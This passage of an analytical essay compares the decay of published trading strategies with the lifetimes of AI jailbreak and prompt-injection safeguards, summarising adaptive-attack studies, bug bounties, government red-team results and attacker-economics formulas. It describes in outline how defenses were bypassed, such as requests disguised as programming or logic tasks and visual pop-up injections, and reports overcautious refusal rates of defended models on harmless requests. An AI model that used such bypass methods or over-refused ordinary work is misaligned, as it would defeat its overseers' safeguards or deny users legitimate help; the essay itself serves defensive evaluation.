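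Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why testing a defense on a fixed set of attacks is misleading. First, developers often build a defense from known attacks, and the public collections of attacks are small, so the defense may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Second, attackers can try anything, so a real attack will usually differ from those in the collections. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

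The 12 failures don't show that every possible design fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that would have resisted most of these attacks, just as the 2018 review left out defenses with proofs. They skipped agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because injected instructions could not have affected the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents are less useful, since they can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

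### New tests in 2026

Defenses that read a model's internal activity can still be bypassed. The inventors of one such defense, JBShield, had reported that attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time in some settings, including when an attack was modified to weaken one of the defense's two signals. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) raised the success rate to 46 percent on average and 53 percent at most. Against the full system, which also steers the model toward safer answers, the rate was 31 percent. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the weakness. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that another internal detector, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of the paper's adaptive attacks.

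Both teams propose replacements. Derya and Sunar's defense limited adaptive attacks to a 7 percent success rate and made them take 13 times as much computation. The detector from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues still caught 85 percent of adaptive attacks on one model. These results are encouraging, but each team tested its own defense, and almost all of the 13 image defenses had also passed their inventors' tests.

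*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for agents that use websites. The test pages had innocent-looking pop-ups that led to a harmful download, a fake login or a request for permissions. An automated attacker revised each page over up to ten rounds. These adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, whether the agent worked from screenshots alone or also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

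That average is weak evidence of adaptation, because the original pages already succeeded about 90 percent of the time with no defense, and most defenses barely lowered that rate. The table separates the two effects for agents that also received the list. The older test used pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted.

| Defense | Older test | New fixed pages | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
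| None | 35% | 89% | – |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70% | 74% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 16% | 81% |

WARD-2B and DeAction lost most of their protection when the pop-ups changed, before anyone had adapted an attack to either defense. SnapGuard did much better on the new fixed pages, partly because plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger its image-complexity check, which produced nearly all its alarms. It lost most of its protection once the attacker could revise the pages.

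Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. This lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero, but the retrained detector flagged 77 percent of harmless pop-ups.

### A defense that mostly held

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial exception. The paper studies a defense that asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If the model judges that it is, the model describes any attached image in words and answers again from the description alone. The defense did almost nothing against disguised, text-only harmful requests, but became effective when the researchers attached an unrelated picture.

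In a test of 50 requests disguised as programming tasks, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 78 percent with no defense and 6 percent with the defense and picture. The best adaptive attack raised the defended rate to 24 percent, so the defense kept three-quarters of its protection (54 of 72 percentage points). With requests disguised as logic problems, the defended rate rose only from 10 to 12 percent, compared with 62 percent with no defense.

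The researchers explicitly decline to call this a robust defense. They tried only two adaptive attacks, separately and together, on one model. Attaching a picture to every request also led models to refuse 20 to 79 percent of harmless ones. Attaching it only to requests that a detector flagged as suspicious avoided this, but the detector recognized just 12 to 16 percent of the logic problems. The result shows that defenses don't always fail almost completely under adaptive attack, though a more determined attacker might have done better.

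### Time from publication to failure

The table lists when 11 of these defenses and their failures under adaptive attack became public. For PIGuard, it uses the date of *InjecGuard*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same filter. In-Context Defense, which shows a web agent examples of cautious behavior, comes from the web-agent tests.

| Defense | Published | Failure published | Months |
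|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |
| DataSentinel | April 2025 | October 2025 | 6 |
| WARD | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 |
| SnapGuard | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 |
| MELON | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| PIGuard | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 |
| Circuit Breakers | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 |
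| In-Context Defense | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | January 2024 | October 2025 | 21 |

The median is 12 months, but this doesn't measure how long a defense lasts. The third column has only two dates because two teams each tested many defenses at once. Meta-SecAlign's interval is a seventh of Robust Prompt Optimization's because it was newer when Nasr and colleagues tested it, not because it failed that much faster. If they had published a year later, all eight of their intervals would be 12 months longer.

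How long Circuit Breakers lasted depends on which attacks are counted. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reported an attack with a 100 percent success rate in July 2024, one month after the defense appeared. The attack altered the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to other settings. Counting this attack shortens the interval for Circuit Breakers from 16 months to 1 and lowers the table's median from 12 months to 8.

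The measured interval also depends on the starting date. Counting from PIGuard's conference paper, which appeared in July 2025, would make its interval 3 months instead of 12. Five of the 13 image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in February 2020 were published that same year.

Each interval is at best an upper limit on the time to the first successful attack, since someone may have succeeded earlier without publishing. It may also include months in which nobody tried. Most research defenses protect few real users, unlike the safeguards on a company's chatbot, so attackers gain little by defeating them. The number of attempts needed to break a defense is a better guide to its strength. In the October 2025 tests, the typical successful search took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defense, and an attacker could have made that many in the first week.

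### Why this looks more like overfitting than decay

The gap between static and adaptive test results is more like overfitting in finance than gradual decay. Overfitting shows up as soon as the original sample ends. The gap between tests also needs no time to develop, because researchers can run both on the same unchanged defense on the same day. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data it did not see in training.

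Tramèr and colleagues broke the image defenses with existing techniques, so those defenses were probably as weak when they were published as when they were broken. WARD-2B and DeAction failed on new pop-ups that nobody had tailored to them, just as an overfitted trading strategy fails on new data even if it has no competitors.

The resemblance to overfitting isn't exact, because test data are usually a random sample, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for the worst case. A defense that has learned something real about attacks could still fail against someone who looks for the exceptions. SnapGuard's loss on the revised pages and the 19 points that attackers gained from knowing how MELON worked are both effects of an adversary, which overfitting doesn't involve.

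These results may also include some true decay, because attackers' tools improve. Nasr and colleagues generated attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not exist when StruQ or Spotlighting was published. The same search with the models available in early 2024 might have needed more attempts or failed more often. To measure this decay, researchers would have to run an adaptive test when a defense is published and repeat it later with the same budget and newer tools.

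A decay rate can be badly wrong without the first of those tests. Suppose an analyst took MELON's perfect static score as its strength in February 2025 and the 11 percent of attacks it stopped in the adaptive test as its strength that October. Fitting an exponential curve to those two points gives a half-life of about two and a half months. But if MELON would also have stopped only 11 percent of attacks in an adaptive test in February, it did not decay over those eight months.

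## Jailbreak safeguards on deployed models

The safeguards on a popular chatbot attract far more attackers than research defenses do. AI companies also pay outsiders to attack these safeguards, and the companies record how long they take to succeed. These records come closer than the research tests to measuring how long a safeguard lasts, although companies usually change the safeguard between tests.

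### Layers around a model

The innermost safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests. A company can add an input classifier, which checks what the user types, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. OpenAI also looks for misuse after it has happened and tries to disrupt the people behind it. A company can ban accounts that keep setting off its classifiers, pay bounties to people who report flaws, and offer its most capable models only to customers it has vetted.

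Classifiers make each attempt less likely to succeed, and bans limit the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 0.4 percent of the time, as with MELON, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Banning each account after 20 failures would lower that chance to about 8 percent per account. How much the ban helps depends on how hard it is to open another account.

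### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's classifiers are called constitutional because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model uses the rules to write sample requests and answers, which Anthropic then uses to train the classifiers. Anthropic can therefore prepare for a new threat by editing the rules, whereas a bank has to wait for customers to dispute charges.

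Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a private bounty. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model to answer most of a set of forbidden requests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

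None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let users see a little more text after the output classifier had flagged it. The researchers didn't count this against the classifiers, but in a deployed product an attacker could have exploited the error just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

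On a sample of the participants' requests, attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one trained to refuse. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 percent. Most of the protection in this test came from the classifiers.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. The improved version that lowered the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

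Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, describes a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025. The 339 participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. In the first five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. On the last two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

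Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the public challenge, so the results are a rare record of a fixed safeguard facing many motivated attackers. The classifiers lasted five days, compared with two months for the prototype in the private bounty, but the challenge attracted about 530 hours of work a day and the bounty about 80. One person working full time would need almost two years to put in the challenge's 3,700 hours.

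A real attack could take more or less time than these five days. Participants could quickly check with an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. But Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on February 5, about three days before the first complete success. A criminal group or a government might also value a working method at far more than the $20,000 top prize.

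The challenge measured the time to first successful exploitation, but not the time until the classifiers lost half their effect. When it ended, the classifiers had still kept the other 335 participants from completing all the questions. Most of that protection could have disappeared within a day if the winner had published the method.

### The successor system of 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced several failures of the older system to its output classifier, which read the model's answer without the question and so could miss answers that look harmful only in context. They replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads both the question and the answer. The new system was more accurate but cost 50 percent more to run.

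They then lowered the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one, so that

average cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

In the first two-stage version, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The final version replaces the first check with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activity the model has already computed. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the first version's.

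Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by offering a bounty for flaws. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Attempts per flaw | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
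| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is well established, but the gain in strength is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would find three or four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but by chance they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The systems also protected different models in the tests, and some tests used different questions and prizes.

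Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one such attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none that worked against either of the two-stage systems, though they spent about 1,736 hours on the final one. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty without a winner may therefore show only that the best attackers didn't take part.

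Even a successful jailbreak may leave some protection, because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of advanced science, with the questions disguised in the ways that two of the attacks required. Its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one disguise and 49 percent with the other. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that impair the model less, so this protection could erode too.

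### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how much working time an expert needs to find one. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

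The expert broke the earlier model with a weakness that was already public but had to develop a new method for the later one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from closing known holes. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, because safeguards differ so much at any one time. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

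A later test also shows no clear rise beyond 7 hours, though it covered a different subject. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied.

These tests measure different things, so their results cannot go on one scale.

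| Test | Calendar time | Working time | Attempts | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | 2 months | 4,720 hours, all participants | – | No |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 7 days | 3,700 hours, all participants | 300,000 chats | Yes, after day 5 |
| Two stages with probe | – | 1,736 hours, all participants | 198,000 | No |
| UK institute, earlier model | – | 10 minutes, experts only | – | Yes |
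| UK institute, later model | – | Over 7 hours, experts only | – | Yes |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | – | 6 hours, experts only | – | Yes |

The bounty totals include the hours of everyone who failed, while the institute's figures cover only its own successful work. Anthropic's 3,700 hours are therefore not evidence that its classifiers were 500 times as strong as those on the later model the institute tested.

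It may seem contradictory that jailbreaks are getting harder while every tested system still breaks. But the institute's experts can keep working until they succeed, so a system that lasts 7 hours and one that lasts 10 minutes both go down as broken. The difference matters to attackers with less time. If successes come at a constant average rate, the chance of finding a jailbreak within h hours is

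P(h) = 1 − e^(−h/m)

where m is the average time needed. The table applies this to the institute's two models, treating its single measurements as averages.

| Time the attacker spends | Average of 10 minutes | Average of 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 hour | Over 99% | 13% |
| 40 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The stronger safeguard stops most people who try for an hour but almost nobody who tries for a week. The figures are based on experts who each start from scratch. The institute expects novices to take far longer, but attackers no longer start from scratch once somebody shares a method.

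### Results from 2026

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures safeguards by the estimated cost of breaking them. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It broke two other leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each. The $14,000 is a lower bound that applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried.

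Other testers did break GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the model), which says the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those specific attacks before release. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, since FAR.AI tested the repaired model with its own attacks. But a system that fails in every round, after repairs to earlier versions, probably has more undiscovered weaknesses.

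OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked the model with its newest automated tools. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether earlier fixes still work, but it is a static test.

Whether a safeguard has been broken can also depend on the definition. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that talking a model out of a refusal is different from getting past the separate classifiers that block the most dangerous requests. The time to first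 exploitation was therefore very short if the hacker's definition is used, but nobody had yet succeeded under Anthropic's.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A common scale would make such reports easier to compare across companies, especially if companies also published how many hours testers spent looking for jailbreaks.

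### How fast defenders make repairs

The harm from a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working as well as on how long it takes to find. Suppose attackers need an average of f days to find a new one, and the company then needs r days to notice and block it. If this cycle repeats,

share of time exposed = r / (f + r)

If attackers take 30 days to find a working method (f = 30) and repairs take 7 days (r = 7), attackers have a working method 19 percent of the time. Doubling the search time to 60 days lowers this to 10 percent, and so does halving the repair time to 3.5 days. Faster repairs can therefore compensate for a weaker safeguard, unless a single success would be a disaster.

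Peng and colleagues made the case for this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They had a language model generate many variations on one example of each type of jailbreak, then trained an input classifier on them. This lowered the success rate of those types by a factor of more than 240, and of less familiar types by a factor of more than 15. The experiment shows that a repair may need very few examples, but it didn't test how many days the repair would take or how attackers would respond.

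SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest dates for an actual repair. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's model before its release on November 17, 2026. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, including one that refused every such request, so the repair took at most a week.

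No attacker had caused the problem. Comparable test versions of earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused these requests more often, so the trained refusals had weakened between models. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused the requests throughout, so the other safeguards made up for the weaker refusals. SecureBio's result shows that the new version passed the test that had exposed the problem, but not that it would pass an adaptive test.

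Repairs can be hard to confirm. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes an arrangement that should speed up such checks. The institute tests OpenAI's safeguards continuously, not just before a launch, and quickly exchanges results with OpenAI's engineers.

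A week is probably optimistic for a deployed model. SecureBio told OpenAI exactly what was wrong, but a criminal who finds a jailbreak keeps quiet, so the company first has to discover it from suspicious traffic. AI companies do not seem to publish how long this typically takes. After its public challenge, Anthropic suggested that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness, but it gave no schedule.

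### How long shared jailbreaks keep working

*Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2024), the best-known source of evidence on how long shared jailbreaks last, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded 95 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

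The 240 days are not a typical lifetime. Shen and colleagues singled out these five prompts because they worked so well, and most of the others may have stopped working much sooner. For the oldest prompt, the figure is a lower bound, because the prompt still worked when they tested it. A prompt that stayed online for eight months may also have failed for part of that time, because OpenAI was updating its models.

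No newer survey of the same kind seems to exist, but two tests offer some evidence. The UK institute's 10-minute jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, so at least one leading model from 2024 or 2025 was still vulnerable to an old method. In Anthropic's private bounty, however, none of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks, although these still worked on models without classifiers. Shared prompts probably stop working sooner on the best-defended models than they did in 2023, but these tests don't show how much sooner.

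### Restricting who can attack

A company can also limit who can use its strongest models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's two products are the same model, with classifiers added only to Fable. Anthropic reports that in the June 2026 versions, Fable's classifiers hand cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable performs about as well as that model on such tasks. Someone who gets past the classifiers gains only the underlying model's advantage over Opus 4.8, which is less than they would gain if Fable otherwise refused to answer.

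OpenAI likewise offers approved security teams a specialized model, announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November 2026, and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Vetting reduces the number of people who can look for a jailbreak and gives them more to lose from a ban, but it doesn't make a jailbreak harder to find. It also doesn't protect against approved customers who misuse the model or lose control of their accounts.

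These restrictions also burden legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions triggers the switch to the older model. Fable users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Soon after the June launch, according to Anthropic, the US government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company could comply only by cutting off everyone, and it later restored Fable worldwide.

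None of these measures works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An open-weight model's safeguards are completely fixed, so an attack that works on a downloaded copy will always work on that copy.

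## Which findings from finance carry over to AI safeguards

Researchers have tracked more trading strategies than AI safeguards, and have tracked them for longer. The table compares the main cases. An empty cell means nobody measured that quantity. A placebo is a comparable case in which opponents had learned nothing or had no chance to adapt.

| Case | What was fixed | Who adapted | Time to first exploitation | Time to half effect | Final level measured | Placebo |
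|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published US stock predictors | Trading rule | Other traders | | 5 to 10 years after the original sample | About 40% | Yes, unpublished predictors |
| Simulated stock strategy, 1995–2007 | Trading rule | Probably rival funds | | 2.4 years at first, 4.2 later | 9%, still falling | |
| New defenses at Hotmail | One defense | Spammers | Within a week | | | |
| Rules against single spam tricks | Rule | Spammers | | About 3 years | | |
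| Spam filter on two people's mail | Whole filter | Nobody in particular | | Not within 7 to 10 months | Over 99% of pairs ranked correctly | Nearly one itself |
| Card-fraud model | Model | Nobody, since the payments were replayed | | | 83 to 96% of a retrained model's catch | Nearly one itself |
| Chip on British cards | Chip design, roughly | Card thieves | | Not in two decades | | |
| Drebin malware detector | Detector | Malware authors, mostly with other targets | | About 2 years | No stable level | |
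| MELON, a research defense | Defense | Researchers | 20 attempts | | 11% of attacks stopped | Yes, attackers who didn't know the defense |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Classifiers | 339 participants | 5 days | | | |
| Two models tested by the UK institute | All safeguards | Experts | 10 minutes and over 7 hours of work | | | |

No case has both the time to first exploitation and the time it took for the effect to fall by half. Jailbreak testers usually stop once somebody succeeds, and researchers who follow a long decline rarely know who succeeded first.

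### Partial decline

The average published predictor's return settled near 40 percent of its original level, but trading costs would have taken nearly all of what remained. The 40 percent therefore reflects the cost of trading stocks, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a spam filter.

Attackers seeking profit, like traders, have reason to stop when an attempt costs more than it earns on average. Suppose an attempt to get past a safeguard costs $5, succeeds 1 percent of the time and earns $300 when it does. The average attempt earns $3, so the attacker gives up and the safeguard keeps working against him. If better tools cut the cost to 50 cents, he continues, even though the safeguard is no weaker than before.

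Some of the AI cases fit this pattern. On one model, MELON lowered competition participants' success rate from 11.1 to 0.4 percent, and Anthropic's classifiers kept 335 of 339 people from completing its public challenge. Other cases contradict it: the ordinary spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game went from catching four-fifths of the spam to catching none, and most of the 13 image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked added no protection. The UK institute's tests provide no evidence either way because they record when an expert succeeds, not how many other people would have failed.

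How much a safeguard erodes depends largely on who is attacking it. It can remain mostly effective against a crowd even after one expert has defeated it completely. The expert is the bigger concern for weapons, unlike spam, where the crowd matters more.

### Cheap targets

Finance offers mixed evidence that targets that are cheap to exploit erode first. Larger stocks are the easiest to trade, and anomalies among them kept 27 percent of their earlier return, compared with 40 percent among all stocks. But of McLean and Pontiff's five measures of trading cost, only trading volume clearly predicted a larger loss of return.

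Evidence from safeguards supports more strongly than evidence from finance the idea that signals last longer when adversaries find them harder to change. Spammers dropped the letter codes that Hotmail had learned to detect, which took almost no effort, but kept sending from hijacked computers that did not identify themselves properly. In the two-mailbox test, message wording went out of date faster than technical headers. The contrast between Hotmail and SpamAssassin suggests that how much adversaries stand to gain matters as well as how hard the signal is to change.

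Jailbreak tests show that some safeguards are much easier to break than others. They don't show that attackers choose the easiest ones first, because the testers chose their own targets and most were not trying to profit from the answers. Evidence from payment fraud only partly supports the idea that attackers move to easier targets. Thieves took copied British cards to countries without chip terminals, but the evidence that chips drove them to online fraud is weak.

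### Overfitting

Overfitting explains at most 26 of the 58 percentage points that returns lost after publication, or 45 percent of the decline. A similar calculation works for Drebin, which scored 0.85 on shuffled data, 0.75 in the first three months of a realistic test and 0.50 on average over four years. The first drop, of 0.10, is 29 percent of the total decline of 0.35. Shuffling explains at most that share, because some of the drop may be real drift during the three months.

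For research defenses against jailbreaks, a larger share of the apparent decline is not decay. PIGuard stopped every attack in a static test but only 29 percent in an adaptive one, and none of that gap is decay. The chip cards and Anthropic's challenge can't be used to estimate this share, because neither has an earlier test score to compare with later performance.

This finding therefore carries over to AI safeguards. Anyone estimating how long a safeguard will last should first discount the developer's own test results, because a defense that blocks 100 percent of known attacks in testing may block only 30 percent of attacks when first deployed.

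### Isolated markets

Returns on anomalies did not reliably fall in the 38 foreign markets that Jacobs and Müller studied, probably because barriers kept arbitrage money out. The closest equivalents are safeguards that few people have a reason to attack. The filter on two people's mail fits this finding, since it lost little accuracy over most of a year. Drebin does not, because it lost half its score in two years even though criminals had little reason to target it.

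Attackers can also reach a small target by accident. A spammer who rewrites a message to beat a large provider sends the same version to everyone else. The counterfeiters who went abroad moved toward the markets with the least modern equipment, which is the opposite of what arbitrageurs do. Isolation protects a safeguard only if attackers have little to gain from defeating it and it doesn't share weaknesses with a more popular one. A company could imitate the barriers around foreign stock markets by vetting its customers, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer vetting makes a safeguard last.

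### Newer disclosures

Among the strategies Falck, Rej and Thesmar collected, those published a year later lost about 5 percentage points more of their performance. Cheaper trading after 2004 could explain this just as well as faster copying.

The jailbreak evidence, by contrast, shows that a newer safeguard need not have a shorter life. Experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and over 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Anthropic's bounties turned up one serious flaw per 53,000 attempts at first and one per 198,000 later. These gains came from better design, so they don't show that attackers have become slower. Spam and malware studies cover too few starting years to separate a trend in lifetimes from luck.

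### Shared methods

The quant funds that lost money together in August 2007 held similar positions, so each fund's forced sales added to the others' losses. AI safeguards can also be similar, but they have no equivalent of forced sales. One automated search got past each of the seven defenses added to Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 71 percent of the time, and the UK institute broke a leading model with a weakness that was already public. Many products also run on the same few models, so one jailbreak could work on all of them.

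A forced sale by one fund lowers the price of stocks its competitors also hold, but the failure of one company's classifier doesn't weaken a competitor's classifier. It may even help the competitor, if they hear about the attack and block it. No study of spam, fraud or deployed chatbots seems to have measured whether independent safeguards fail at the same time, so the size of this risk is unknown.

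### How using a weakness differs from trading on a mispricing

A mispricing shrinks as people trade on it, but a weakness in a safeguard stays open until the defender fixes it, which can take a long time. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch software flaws that attackers were known to be using.

Finance's use of averages also carries over poorly to safeguards against disasters, for which the time to first exploitation is more informative. Investors earn the average return of their strategies, so one who holds 100 equally profitable strategies and loses one has lost 1 percent of his return. But a company that blocks 99 of 100 ways to get weapons instructions from its chatbot may have protected nobody, because an attacker needs only the one that is left.

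Copying has different effects too. A trader who shares a strategy loses part of the profit, whereas an attacker who shares a jailbreak can still use it, but makes it more likely that the defender will notice. Suppose each use of the jailbreak has a chance q of alerting the company, everyone together uses it m times a day, and a repair takes r days. The expected number of uses before the repair is

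total uses = 1/q + m × r

With q at 0.001 and a repair time of 7 days, a jailbreak used 10 times a day gets about 1,070 uses. If it spreads and people use it 1,000 times a day, the company notices after about one day instead of 100, but the jailbreak gets about 8,000 uses. The number of uses before the company notices stays at 1,000, so all the additional harm comes from uses during the repair. If the repair took 87 days, the jailbreak that spread would get 88,000 uses.

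Only some attacks become less profitable when others copy them, as trading strategies do. For example, heavy reuse makes a spam message easier to recognize, and two thieves can't spend the same money from a stolen card.

### Why years cannot be carried over

Traders learn slowly because returns are noisy. If a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio S, the t-statistic of its average return after T years is about

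t = S × √T, so T = (t / S)²

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Checking the returns daily instead of monthly doesn't shorten this, because daily returns are noisier relative to their average by just enough to cancel the benefit of having more of them.

A trader can copy a published strategy without a long wait, because the study comes with decades of past data. But he may need 16 years to find out whether the strategy still works. Rivals may therefore be slow to enter a profitable strategy and to leave one that has stopped making money.

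An attacker can produce his own evidence. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is

n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this is 58.4, so he needs 59 attempts. The table also includes two success rates from earlier tests: 0.4 percent of competition attempts beat MELON, and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system revealed one serious flaw.

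| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed | At 1 attempt a day | At 100 attempts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 months | 35 minutes |
| 0.4% | 748 | 2 years | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 198,000 | About 593,000 | 1,600 years | 8 months |

The rate of 100 an hour is realistic, since participants in that last test averaged about 114 attempts per hour of work. The same safeguard can last 35 minutes or two months, depending only on how often people can try. A trader can't speed up the market in this way, so no fixed multiplier converts decay times from finance into lifetimes for safeguards.

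Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a failed idea may add nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts than the formula gives. The formula also applies only if he can tell whether he has succeeded. If a model gives him plausible but wrong instructions for making a poison, he may have to test them in a laboratory, which would make his feedback nearly as slow and noisy as a trader's. This is a reason to hide from attackers that they have been blocked, as Facebook did with phishers, as well as to make blocks harder to avoid.

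### Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

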